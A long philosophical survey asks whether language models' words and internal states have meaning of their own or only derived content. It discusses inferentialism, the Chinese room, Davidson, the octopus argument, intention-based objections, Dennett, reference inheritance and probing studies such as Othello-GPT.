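Many followers of Brandom do not think that current models have mastered inferential roles at all. Sambrotta's *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"* (2026) reports and extends an article which argues that models only conform to regularities, whereas speakers follow rules. Brandom calls the attempt to reduce rules to regularities "regularism" and thinks it fails because it leaves no room for mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The ball is scarlet, so it is" with "red" 999 times in a thousand and with "green" once. If its rule is just whatever it regularly does, the rule could be to say "green" once in a thousand times, and that answer would be correct.

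Saying that speakers consult a rule in their heads doesn't solve the problem, because they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on. Brandom's solution is that people treat one another's remarks as right or wrong. When a child calls a scarlet ball green and her father corrects her, he treats her as having made a claim she is responsible for.

Developers correct models too, but Sambrotta thinks this is a different kind of correction. Arai and Tsugawa set out the mathematics of one common method, in which people choose between two answers to the same request and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices. For each pair, the training aims to reduce −ln σ(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the reward model's score for the answer people preferred, *b* is its score for the other answer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns the difference into a number between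 0 and 1. The result is about 0.31 if *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, and about 1.31 if the scores are the other way round. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

This formula doesn't distinguish a false answer from a rude one, since either may lose the comparison. That partly supports Sambrotta. But parents also frown at both falsehood and rudeness, and children still work out the difference. And when developers train models on problems with checkable answers, the reward depends on whether the answer is right, so it is misleading to say that the only standard is which words usually go together.

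The objection also relies on a hasty inference from how a model works to what it can do. A speaker follows rules, even though nobody would find them in a description of her neurons. Arai and Tsugawa warn against this kind of reduction, citing Millière and Buckner's term "redescription fallacy". Brandom's argument shows that a regularity can't *by itself* make anything correct or incorrect, but it leaves open whether a system whose behaviour comes from statistical learning can also be subject to rules. We call the model's "green" a mistake, and the main question is whether the mistake is the model's own or whether only our standards make it one.

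*How LLMs Might Think* (2026) discusses a similar question about inference, using an account from Paul Boghossian. On this account, a thinker who infers a conclusion from a premise must take the premise to support the conclusion, and she can be responsible for reasoning badly. But someone who is wrong about what supports what has still drawn an inference, just as someone who sees a straight stick as bent still sees it. So a model's errors in reasoning do not show whether it infers, taking one claim to support another, or just produces the second claim after the first.

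### Whether a model asserts anything

The most serious objection from within inferentialism is that a model can track commitments without undertaking any. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes contributing to a conversation from participating in the game of giving and asking for reasons, and argues that models do only the first. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) describes one consequence. When readers find claims in a text that an effect is large and the evidence is settled, they may use them as premises. If the evidence doesn't support such confidence, the error spreads to the readers' conclusions, and the source will never have to answer for those.

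Chatbots do give reasons and withdraw claims when users object. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad examined a short answer by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to the question of whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He rephrased the issue in more morally loaded terms, then introduced a supposed finding that conflicted with one of the answer's premises. He found that the model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but that it "does not cleanly own withdrawals". This is a sensible way to apply Brandom's standard, but we can't learn much about models in general from one short answer, and many people don't cleanly own their withdrawals either.

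A larger test could check whether a model stays consistent with what its claims imply. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that anyone who says Paris is the capital of France is also committed to Paris being a city in France, and it proposes a quantitative measure of a model's stability. A model that scored badly could hardly count as having mastered the roles of the words, but a good score would leave open whether the model was committed to anything or just very consistent.

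It is unclear what would have the commitment. The same weights can produce "Felix is in the maple" in one conversation and "Felix is in the kitchen" in another at the same moment. If a person did this, we would accuse her of lying or of losing track. We could say instead that each conversation has its own speaker, whose commitments are recorded in the text so far. But that speaker disappears when the conversation ends, so nobody can hold it to those commitments the next day. This is less of a problem if the product stores memories between conversations.

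Sambrotta discusses three ways of understanding what chatbots say. The first is that they make assertions on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does. Sambrotta objects that usually no identifiable person or body is responsible for what a chatbot says. That is right for much casual use, but if an airline's chatbot tells a customer that she can have a refund, it is natural to hold the airline to it. The airline has then asserted something through the chatbot.

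Sambrotta also cites Williams and Bayne's suggestion that chatbots are partway to asserting, like children learning to talk. He rejects it because he thinks models respond only to statistical norms, so his objection is no stronger than the argument about regularities. The last suggestion is that users engage in a kind of make-believe. Make-believe can convey facts, as when someone who says that a town is on the heel of the Italian boot pretends that Italy is a boot to say where the town is. Sambrotta takes this to support the view that chatbots simulate assertions, and proposes calling their outputs "degenerate speech acts".

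Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives models more credit. When a model answers that Paris is the capital of France, people plan journeys around the answer, infer that Paris is in France, and reject the claim that Lyon is the capital. If they challenge the answer, the model adjusts. Leighton concludes that models are responsive to norms but do not own them, since they can't treat their claims as commitments they are accountable for. He thinks this responsiveness is enough for taking part in linguistic practice. This helpful distinction does not settle whether models have concepts, because Leighton accepts that models have no beliefs and that maps and written notes can also have meaning.

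Someone like Simonelli could say that concepts require only responsiveness, since a woman who reads Portuguese well but never speaks or writes it can still follow an argument in it. But she makes assertions in her own language, and she uses her own beliefs to work out what the author is talking about, as Tom did with Ruth. A scorekeeper with no commitments could record only how other people would put things. So an inferentialist who credits models with thoughts about cats and trees has a reason to look for something in them that works like a commitment of their own. A model's stable tendency to rely on one claim and reject others might count as one, but only if it lasts from one occasion to the next.

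*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* raises a related difficulty about truth. If someone learned to sort finished chess positions into wins and losses without realising that players try to win, we would not say that she understood winning. Similarly, we do not understand truth unless we know that speakers should avoid asserting falsehoods. A model can state this rule, and developers train models to avoid falsehoods. But if a model avoids them only in the way it avoids bad spelling, it is hard to say that truth has any special role in what it does.

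### Deferring to other people

People often use words whose inferential roles they have not fully mastered. In an example of Burge's, a man tells his doctor that he has arthritis in his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. He had a false belief about arthritis all along, so he could think about arthritis without knowing everything that follows from the word. People also make claims they can't defend on their own. If someone doubted what we said about the distance to the sun, most of us would refer them to an astronomer, and Brandom counts this as a legitimate way to defend a claim.

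A text-only model is in a similar position to Tom, who never looked out of the window and relied on Ruth. This similarity is a good reply to the complaint that a model can't have any concept of red because it has never seen anything red. If the man had some concept of arthritis before the doctor corrected him, then partial mastery of a word can be enough for having a concept, and Chalmers's point that a thinker without senses could not *fully* master "red" does not rule out a model having some concept of red.

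It is a weaker reply to the complaint about commitments, because deferring is something a speaker does responsibly. Tom can say who told him about Felix, and he should stop repeating the claim when Ruth takes it back. A model's weights do not change when someone retracts a text it was trained on, so without new input the model may go on making the claim. If it can search, it may find the retraction and change its answer, as we would expect of someone who really was deferring. But it may also repeat the old claim the next time somebody asks.

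## The case that language models have only derived content

Someone who doubts that a language model has any commitments can still find its sentences meaningful, because readers supply the meaning. Several philosophers and computer scientists think that a model's sentences have no content beyond what readers supply. On their view, the words "The cat is in the maple" on a screen, like ink on a page, are about a cat only because people take them to be. Their arguments rest on different grounds, so one argument could fail to apply to a system while another still applied.

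### The Chinese room

The oldest of these arguments is in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). His target was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he did not, because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

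Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside give him a second batch and then a third, along with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and choosing which symbols to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he passes back answers. With good enough rules, his answers would be as good as a native speaker's, yet he would not understand a word of Chinese. A computer running these rules as a program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running the program does not make the computer understand anything either.

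This would prove only Searle's claim that nothing could understand just because it runs a certain program. He thinks that machines can think, since he counts brains as machines, and he allows that Martians made of different stuff might think too. On his view, a program has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning it has rules for handling symbols by their shape but nothing that makes the symbols stand for anything. If a computer's states seem to be about anything, he thinks, that is only because programmers and users read a meaning into them.

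A language model's rules come from training instead of being written by hand, but this makes no difference to the argument, because a person could in principle do the model's arithmetic with pencil and paper. A network that uses 100 billion weights for each token does roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token, so a person doing one a second would need over 6,000 years to produce a single token.

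The best reply is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle calls this the systems reply. He answers that if the man memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still not understand any Chinese.

But the man's ignorance of Chinese does not show that nothing inside him understands it. A part of a person can do things that the person cannot. For example, a woman's visual system works out how far away things are, although she has no idea how to do this herself. Searle also says that the part of the man that handles Chinese knows only that one squiggle follows another, but this assumes what he needs to show. His stronger argument is that good answers don't prove that the system understands. If input, processing and output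 were enough, he says, we would have to say that his stomach understands too. So a defender of the systems reply needs to explain what gives a system's states their content, perhaps their function or their role in reasoning. If there is a good account of this kind, the man's ignorance does not count against it.

### A history with dogs

Davidson also thinks that a computer could produce excellent sentences without meaning anything by them, but he attributes this to the computer's history. His essay *Turing's Test* is named after a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think with whether an interrogator, exchanging typed messages with a computer and a person, could tell which was which. In Davidson's version, the interrogator faces a single object and has to decide whether it thinks.

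Suppose the object's answers are grammatical and relevant and show knowledge of the world. Davidson accepts that this cannot be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but the thought could be a programmer's. A programmer who knows what "dog" means could have given the object only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in the answers, although the object would mean nothing by them. To find out whether the object means anything, the interrogator has to see how its words depend on things they can both observe, as in triangulation, and he cannot see this from typed messages.

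A computer could have sensors and a program that make it produce "That's a dog" when somebody asks and a dog is in range. Davidson sees no reason to think that the computer means anything by the sentence, because it has never had any experience of dogs. He compares it with a person who has only ever met "cogs", creatures that look just like dogs but are not dogs. When this person first meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word "dog" applies to cogs.

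If the argument works, it shows that meaning requires a certain kind of history, but it doesn't rule out a thinking artefact. In a companion essay, Davidson writes that he would not be greatly surprised to learn that the philosopher Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, and that the discovery would not change his view of Dennett's mind. An artefact could think if it resembled a person in important ways and had learned from its dealings with the world.

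Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, applies the objection to language models and concludes that they fail to overcome it. But part of the story does not fit them, because no programmer tells a model what "dog" means. The word is connected to the animals through a huge number of writers, many of whom have met dogs. Davidson would presumably say that those writers know about dogs and the model does not. Yet he also says that you do not know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which suggests that letters can sometimes be enough contact. He could answer that a letter-writer already knows from experience what people are, while a text-only model has no such experience.

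Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some thoughts require a causal connection with what they are about. Someone with no such connection to Socrates could not think about him, but could still think about other things. A person who dreams of a pink elephant is thinking, although there is no such elephant. Kuczynski's main example is a brain in a vat that is just like an ordinary person's brain but has no contact with the outside world. He says that it cannot think about Socrates or water, but that it could be as good at mathematics as anyone. It could even have the concept of a leg, because that only requires knowing what legs do.

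This is a good reply to the claim that a thing without the right history cannot think at all. But the example is persuasive because it starts with a brain like ours, which seems obviously to have a mind. We can't start from that assumption with a language model, and Kuczynski leaves it open whether Turing's machine thinks. His distinction still applies to models, though. A text-only model might lack the concept of a dog because it has had no contact with dogs, yet still have the concept of addition.

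### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, aimed their argument specifically at language models, which were then far weaker than they are now. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It cannot see the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and in time it learns to predict how one of the speakers will reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the remaining islander reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus would have no idea what to suggest, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

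This has not held up as a prediction about models, since people have written a great deal about bears and current chatbots readily give advice about them. But the argument does not depend on the prediction. According to one summary of *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller take meaning to be the relation between a linguistic form, such as a string of letters, and what someone intends to communicate with it. The octopus has access to only the form, like someone who has to work out which key opens which door by examining only the keys. If the islander finds the octopus's small talk meaningful, it is because she makes sense of it herself.

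If sound, the argument proves that a system cannot learn meaning from form alone. It is about learning, so it does not rule out machines that understand, and Bender and Koller restrict it to systems trained only to predict strings. Most chatbots no longer fit that description, because they receive further training and many also take in images. How much the further training helps is debatable, since a good rating from a person does not put a model in contact with the things it describes.

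Even for systems that only predict text, the argument may assume too sharp a split between form and meaning. What people write depends partly on how things are, so the telegraph messages contain a lot of evidence about life on the islands. An octopus that noticed which remarks follow a storm would have learned something about storms, or at least about whatever has that pattern, since other things could be arranged in the same way. One response, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye attribute to Piantadosi and Hill, is that some words get their meaning from their relations to other words, so they need nothing outside the pattern. This is most plausible for words such as "and" and "not". Another response is that the words in the messages already refer to things, because a community of speakers has used them that way, so the messages are more than bare forms.

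### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a model's outputs would be meaningless even if contact with things were not the problem. Their argument has two premises:

1. The outputs of language models can have literal meanings only if the models have "certain kinds of intentions".
2. Language models "cannot plausibly have the right kinds of intentions".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's output lacks even the derived content of a timetable, which has meaning because somebody meant something by it. They adapt an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling through sand happens to leave a trail that looks like an English sentence. A passer-by can read the trail by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and they call the result "ersatz" meaning. They think a model's output has no more meaning than the trail, although the pretence can still teach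 us things. For example, if we ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and the answer mentions bats, it is useful to read "bat" as the name of an animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with a story about Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would say that Sita has said something false, even though her listeners naturally take her to mean the cricket bat. So her intention helps determine what her word means. They extend the point to all words, because the same sounds could belong to any number of possible languages and a speaker has to single out one of them. The intention can be unconscious, as long as Sita has a separate concept for each kind of bat and one of these concepts leads her to speak.

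They base their case for the second premise on how models work. Tokens are often not meaningful units, and "bat" gets the same vector, or list of numbers, whichever kind of bat the writer had in mind. Similar networks can process proteins or brain scans, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye doubt that anything in the vectors even shows that the vectors stand for words. Models are trained only to predict tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers a train and a station, whereas a model has only stored information about which tokens tend to follow which.

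The point about "bat" holds only for the network's initial vector for the word. Attention then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "bat" in "fruit bat" soon differs from the one in "cricket bat". If this difference leads the model to produce text about wings in one case and wickets in the other, it serves some of the same functions as Sita's two concepts. That removes much of the case for saying that a model cannot have even an unconscious counterpart of her intention, though it does not show that either vector is about anything. The point about proteins would also count against brains, because the signals in a nerve are not labelled as sights or sounds either, and nobody concludes from this that brains cannot represent what their owners see.

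Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a better answer to the suggestion that relations between words are enough for meaning. A model might move from two sentences to their conjunction and back, following the logical rules for "and". But an AND gate, a circuit whose output is on only when both of its inputs are on, fits the same pattern without meaning "and". So the word means "and" only if the sentences it joins already express something. This argument is convincing for one word on its own, but an inferentialist will reply that words acquire their roles together, and that no simple circuit has anything like the role of "maple".

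Lederman and Mahowald compare models with photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the copier intends nothing, and a model's outputs might likewise inherit meaning from the texts it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a copier preserves the meaning of the original, while a model is not sensitive to meaning at all. They imagine a community whose language has the same sentences as English but with very different meanings. If everything else stayed the same, a model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights and produce the same outputs.

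That seems right, but a copier would also make the same marks from one of that community's books, and the copy would still mean what the book meant. So a process can pass on meaning without being sensitive to it. The more important difference is that a copier reproduces whole texts, whereas a model produces sentences that perhaps nobody has written. Such a sentence could still inherit the meanings of its words and of the ways it combines them. This would give it derived content, and so more content than an ant's trail has.

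### Systems that see and act

A system that learns from images as well as text is not learning from linguistic form alone, so Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies to it directly. Davidson's argument also weakens, but only if the system has learned from things. Attaching a camera to a finished model would be like giving his computer its dog sensor. Training a model on millions of photographs of dogs gives it a causal history of a sort, though one very different from living with dogs and having someone correct you. Davidson admits that it is unclear exactly what kind of history is necessary.

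Giving a model pictures weakens the argument from missing intentions less, because a network turns pictures into vectors too. Searle thinks it doesn't weaken his argument at all. He imagines himself inside a robot with a television camera and moving limbs. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he gives out move the robot's arms, but he does not know this and understands no more than before. He agrees that we would credit such a robot with a mind if it behaved enough like us, as we do with dogs, but he thinks we should stop once we learned that it was only running a program.

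This answer works only if his answer to the systems reply does. The robot as a whole has states that vary with what is in front of it and guide what it does next. The man inside does not know where his symbols come from, but the same is true of a nerve cell and its signals. Cameras and limbs therefore strengthen the systems reply by giving its defenders evidence besides good answers.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a more cautious claim about how we should talk. Researchers often use words such as "belief" as shorthand for what a program does. He thinks this is harmless as long as it misleads nobody, but he no longer considers it safe with language models because they are so convincing. Some readers took him to mean that a model is nothing but a next-word predictor. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading. When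 he says that models do not literally have beliefs, he means that "belief" is not always the right word for a model, even where it would be right for a person who said the same thing. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as the systems built around a language model become more sophisticated.

Malcolm's cat helps to show why. Given the start of a sentence about the cat, a bare model outputs probabilities for the next token, and it is hard to find anything in this that resembles believing that the cat is in the maple. A chatbot can at least defend the claim when a user questions it. If it also has a camera, it can check the tree, and a robot could carry a ladder to the maple and then move it to the oak when the cat moves. Shanahan thinks the concept of belief is tied to behaviour, and this robot does much more that a belief could explain. His claim does not settle whether the content of the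 robot's states would be original or derived, but it is a reason to specify which system we mean when we ask that question about "the model".

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who report how confident a model is in a claim generally mean it literally, so these reports are true or false. They think it plausible but unproven that models have degrees of confidence. They add that even if models do, scientists' methods for measuring them may not be reliable.

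Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, restates the sceptical view for current systems. He mainly argues that models are not morally responsible for what they produce, partly because their content is only derived. In his example, a person who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that reads 22°C when the temperature is different is merely malfunctioning. He thinks models are like the thermometer, even those that take in images, since those often describe objects that are not in the picture and rely too much on patterns in text. He also includes reasoning models, which in his view select among possible answers by likelihood, consistency or a score, without recognising anything as a reason.

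A language model's poor use of images is weak evidence that it has only derived content. A person with bad eyesight who guesses from context also gets things wrong, but her guesses are still about what is in front of her. Keshet relies more on the claim that training aims at statistical patterns and not at truth. He also says that developers use sampling, the random choice of the next token, only after training. Both claims are true of pretraining. But training on problems with checkable answers typically uses sampling too, and it rewards correct answers, though this does not make the model responsible for them.

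### Whether human content is derived too

Keshet's contrast between the person and the thermometer assumes that the person's thoughts have original content. Daniel Dennett argues in "The Myth of Original Intentionality" and related work that the content of our thoughts is also derived, and that it comes from natural selection.

One of his examples is a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. It goes into a certain state when someone inserts a quarter, and if a worthless metal disc puts it into the same state, it has made an error. Suppose its owners ship it to Panama, where it happens to accept a local coin, the quarter-balboa, equally well. In its new use, the same state indicates a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter that triggers it counts as an error. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so the meaning of its state depends on what people use the machine for.

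Dennett thinks that we are in a similar position to language models. He imagines someone who builds a robot to protect the capsule in which he will hibernate until the twenty-fifth century. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and perhaps make deals with other robots for hundreds of years, with nobody to instruct it. Natural selection shaped us to preserve our genes in much the same way as the builder designed the robot to preserve him, so if the robot's goals and content are derived, ours are too. According to *natural teleology and logic*, Dennett says the same of frogs that snap at lead pellets, since only their evolutionary history makes this a mistake. He counts Davidson, Millikan and Sellars among the philosophers who share his doubts about original content.

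*Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) distinguishes four claims that Dennett appears to make: that humans lack original content, that they have only derived content, that original and derived content do not differ, and that there is no such thing as original content. It concludes that he does not establish any of them for thoughts. The first two seem to overstate his case. Natural selection has no purposes and interprets nothing, so it cannot give a frog's state meaning the way the machine's owners give meaning to its states. The frog's content is therefore original, even though its ancestry explains why the frog has it.

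Dennett's comparison still weakens the case against models. It shows that a state can owe its content entirely to an outside process without having merely derived content. So a model's content is not necessarily derived just because developers built the model and training shaped every one of its weights. The drinks machine's owners can change what its state means by putting the machine to a new use, but nobody can change what a frog's states mean by treating its croaks as a code. Likewise, reading a model's "bat" as the name of a cricket bat does not change the internal states that lead it to write about wings, so if those states are about anything, it is not because somebody reads them.

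## The case that language models have content of their own

The claim that a language model has content of its own can mean that its words refer to things, that its internal states represent things, or that it has beliefs. An argument for one of these claims often doesn't support the others. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), imagine a person who knows no French but says French sentences by copying their sounds. We can wonder whether her sentences mean anything, but we don't doubt that she has a mind. Conversely, a model's words might have meaning even if the model has no mind.

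### Words that inherit their reference

People can refer to things they know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke's example is the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Many people believe only one thing about Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, and they are wrong, because Richard Dedekind discovered them first. Yet when they say "Peano", they are talking about Peano and not Dedekind. According to Kripke, this is because names pass along a chain. Peano's parents named him, other people picked up the name from them, and it eventually reached speakers who never met Peano. These speakers refer to him because the chain leads back to him, whatever they believe about him.

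Millière and Buckner report that Mandelkern and Linzen extend this argument to language models. A model gets the name "Peano" from texts whose writers belonged to the chain. Ignorance and error don't stop a person from referring to Peano, so a model's words could also refer to him, even if the model has never met him or makes false claims about him. The argument works only if the model counts as part of the linguistic community.

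Kripke thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from, and a model may lack such intentions. If she hears "Napoleon" and decides to call her pet aardvark that, she has started a new chain. Koch replies that the requirement serves only to keep later uses in line with earlier ones, and that a model's design achieves this because training makes the model reproduce existing patterns of use. Pepp drops the requirement. She points out that people sometimes refer to things involuntarily, and she thinks that even mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

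These replies are plausible for old names but not for new ones. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and make up names for its parts, and these names don't trace back to any earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald, who raise this problem, suggest that the model could have the necessary intention if its behavior is best explained by crediting it with beliefs and intentions. Pepp suggests a more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. Both answers need evidence about the model itself, and the argument from inheritance was supposed to make such evidence unnecessary.

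Grindrod argues, partly from Millikan's theory of language, that models' outputs are meaningful. Millikan thinks that words have functions, much as hearts do. People go on saying "oak" because hearers often enough respond by thinking about oaks, and each new use copies earlier ones. A model's "oak" also descends from these uses, so it could have the same function and the same meaning. Developers would soon retrain a model whose words no longer had the usual effect on readers, so something keeps the model's use in line with its readers' responses. This is a reply to the objection that a speaker keeps using a word because she gets something out of it, whereas a model gets nothing.

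Neither argument shows that the model has a mind. Even if they succeed, its sentences have only derived content, inherited from the people who used the words before. We have to look inside the model to find content of its own.

### A network that learned Othello

The example philosophers discuss most is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player has to trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of her own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained the network on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and never gave it the rules or a picture of a board. It learned to give legal moves a high probability. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all. When the researchers left games with one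 of the four possible opening moves out of the training data, the network did just as well on those games.

To find out how the network did this, the researchers used probes. A probe is a second, simpler network that receives the first network's activations, which are the numbers its layers compute for a given input. Each probe predicted from the activations whether a square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, or about one square per board.

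According to informational theories of representation, a state represents something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Dretske's strict version requires that the state make the fact certain, given the right background conditions. Other versions require only that the state make the fact more probable, and the network's activations easily meet this weaker condition. But the printed list of moves meets it too, since anyone who knows the rules can work out the whole board from it. So carrying information is not enough to make the network's content its own.

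The list also suggests how a probe could mislead us. Suppose the network stored only the moves, and the probe learned the rules of Othello during its own training. The probe could then work out the board by itself, and we would wrongly conclude that the network had done so. For this reason, Goldstein and Levinstein also consider Jerry Fodor's requirement that a representation help cause what the system does.

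Researchers can test this by changing the activations and seeing how the network's predictions change. If a row has an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can move to the empty square because this traps the white disc. If we alter the activations so that the probe classifies the white disc as black, that row has nothing left to trap. A network that uses this information should then give the move a lower probability, unless the move traps something in another direction. Othello-GPT's predictions did change to fit the altered board, even when no legal series of moves could have produced it.

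The impossible boards are the best evidence about what the activations represent. It is much simpler to say that the activations represent the squares than that they represent only earlier moves. In a legal game, the earlier moves settle the colour of every square, so either reading could fit. But no legal series of moves leads to an impossible board, so it is hard to read the altered activations as a record of moves.

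Structural theories also require that the relations among a system's states mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Nanda and colleagues later found that the geometry of Othello-GPT's activations can be mapped onto the board. They could also read the board with linear probes, which do little more than add up weighted activations and so are less likely to be working out the board themselves. A matching structure doesn't settle what the states are about, since a game with different pieces could have the same structure. Such matches are also easy to find, so Millière and Buckner require that the system's success depend on the match, as the interventions suggest Othello-GPT's does.

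A theory based on function can explain how one of these states could be wrong. Training keeps weights that reduce errors in prediction, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Mutations are random and changes to the weights are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why this difference should matter. If tracking the colour of a square helped the network predict moves, then the state that tracks it has the function of doing so. That state is false when it registers a white square as black, whether or not anybody notices.

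This is a good case for original content, but it is unclear what the content is about. The network would have learned just as well from those lists if nobody had ever made an Othello board, so nothing connects its states to physical boards. The states could still be about positions in the game, as a chess player's thoughts can be when she plays without a board. That would be genuine content, but it would not give the network thoughts about anything with a location.

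Lin and colleagues found evidence in 2024 that the network chooses moves using thousands of separate rules of thumb rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make the network less like a mind. But a rule of thumb about one corner of the board can only work if something in the network registers what is in that corner. So the finding counts more against the idea that the network has a coherent understanding of the whole game than against the claim that it represents individual squares.

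### Places, dates and colours

Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) applied the same method to Llama 2, a family of language models trained on ordinary text. They gave the models the names of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's position from the activations, then did the same with events and their dates. In the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, probes on the fiftieth layer's activations at the last token of each name produced a recognisable map of the world, even when the map included only places left out of the probes' training data. They also found single units, which they called space neurons and time neurons, whose activity reliably varied with location or date.

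These findings concern real places, which is an advantage over Othello. But a successful probe shows only that the activations contain information about location. Suppose they recorded only which country each town was in. A probe could learn to put every French town in the middle of France and every Japanese town in the middle of Japan. The plot would look something like a map, even though the activations didn't record latitude or longitude. Even if the activations do contain the coordinates, the model might never use them.

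It would help to intervene as the Othello study did, by changing the state that seems to represent Lyon as being in the south-east of France and checking whether the model's answers about distances, neighbouring towns and train journeys change to match. Millière and Buckner say it is controversial whether models trained on ordinary text use structures that correspond to the real world in the way Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board.

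Patel and Pavlick (2022) earlier found some evidence of use in the behaviour of GPT-3, a text-only model. They gave it grids of zeros with a single 1, along with a few examples that labelled the position of the 1. After seeing examples only for north and east, it could label south and west. They also gave it examples that matched the names of reds to the numbers computers use for colours, and it could then do the same for blues. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours relate to each other, so a few examples were enough for it to match other colours to their numbers. This supports the view that a system without eyes can grasp part of the concept of red, though the numbers do not capture what red looks like.

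Newer methods have made it easier to see which internal states a full-sized model uses to produce its answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced chains of these states in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote rhyming verse, states associated with a possible rhyme became active before it wrote the line leading up to that rhyme. Many of the same states were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and separate parts of the network put the result into a particular language. These findings confirm that internal states in a large model can work together to produce its answers. They also make it less likely that the states stand only for particular words, although a state shared by three languages could still reflect only similar patterns in the three sets of texts.

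Millière and Buckner describe a test for whether a model's mistake comes from a false representation. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". It may have represented the subject as plural, or represented it correctly and gone wrong later. Researchers can use a probe to see which number the activations encode. If they encode plural, researchers can change them to encode singular, and if the model then produces "is", the mistake probably came from the false representation. We could do the same with a model that has read a long story about Malcolm's dog and says that the cat is in the oak. But the test assumes that the activations are supposed to track the subject's number or the cat's location, and a theory of content still has to explain why they are supposed to track that rather than something else.

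### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language. Each definition leads her to more words she doesn't know, so she never gets from the words to the things they refer to. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière have restated this as the vector grounding problem. A language model turns words into vectors and vectors into other vectors, so how could a vector be about a cat unless someone interprets it that way?

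Their answer, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, is that the vector must have a suitable causal connection with cats, and the model's history must have given the vector the function of carrying information about them. The connection can be indirect, through the people who write about cats. Goldstein and Levinstein add that information about a thing does not have to come from that thing. A barometer reading carries information about a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both.

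Function is harder to establish. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting words, so its internal states may have only the function of tracking words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to later training, in which people rate a model's answers partly for accuracy. This training favours states that help the model answer accurately, so it could give a state the function of tracking Paris and not just the word "Paris". If this is right, a model doesn't need a camera or a body to have states about the world. A camera would not be enough either, because training might select the resulting states for something other than tracking what the camera shows.

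One objection is that people reward answers they like or believe, so the function of the model's states may be to track what raters think. If every rater thought that Lyon was the capital of France, training would favour "Lyon". A defender can reply that natural selection doesn't favour truth directly either, yet on Millikan's theory the dog's state is still about where the cat is. Chasing helped the dog's ancestors survive because the prey was there, and raters approve of "Paris" because Paris is the capital and they know it or have looked it up. This reply works well for facts that raters check, but poorly for questions they cannot check or where they prefer a flattering answer to a true one.

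Goldstein and Levinstein think that predicting text may be enough to give a model content of its own. A model that tracks some physics will predict a physics textbook better, so training on prediction could select for states that track physics. They cite experiments by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences produced by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to match the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those hidden states. This shows that a network trained only to predict symbols can learn about the process that produces them. However, the process was mathematical, so the experiment, like the Othello work, leaves it unclear whether the content extends to cats and cities.

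### From representations to beliefs

Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models represent the world, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs. This is because something can represent the world without having beliefs about it, as a map of a city does. On most theories, a belief must also combine with desires to guide action.

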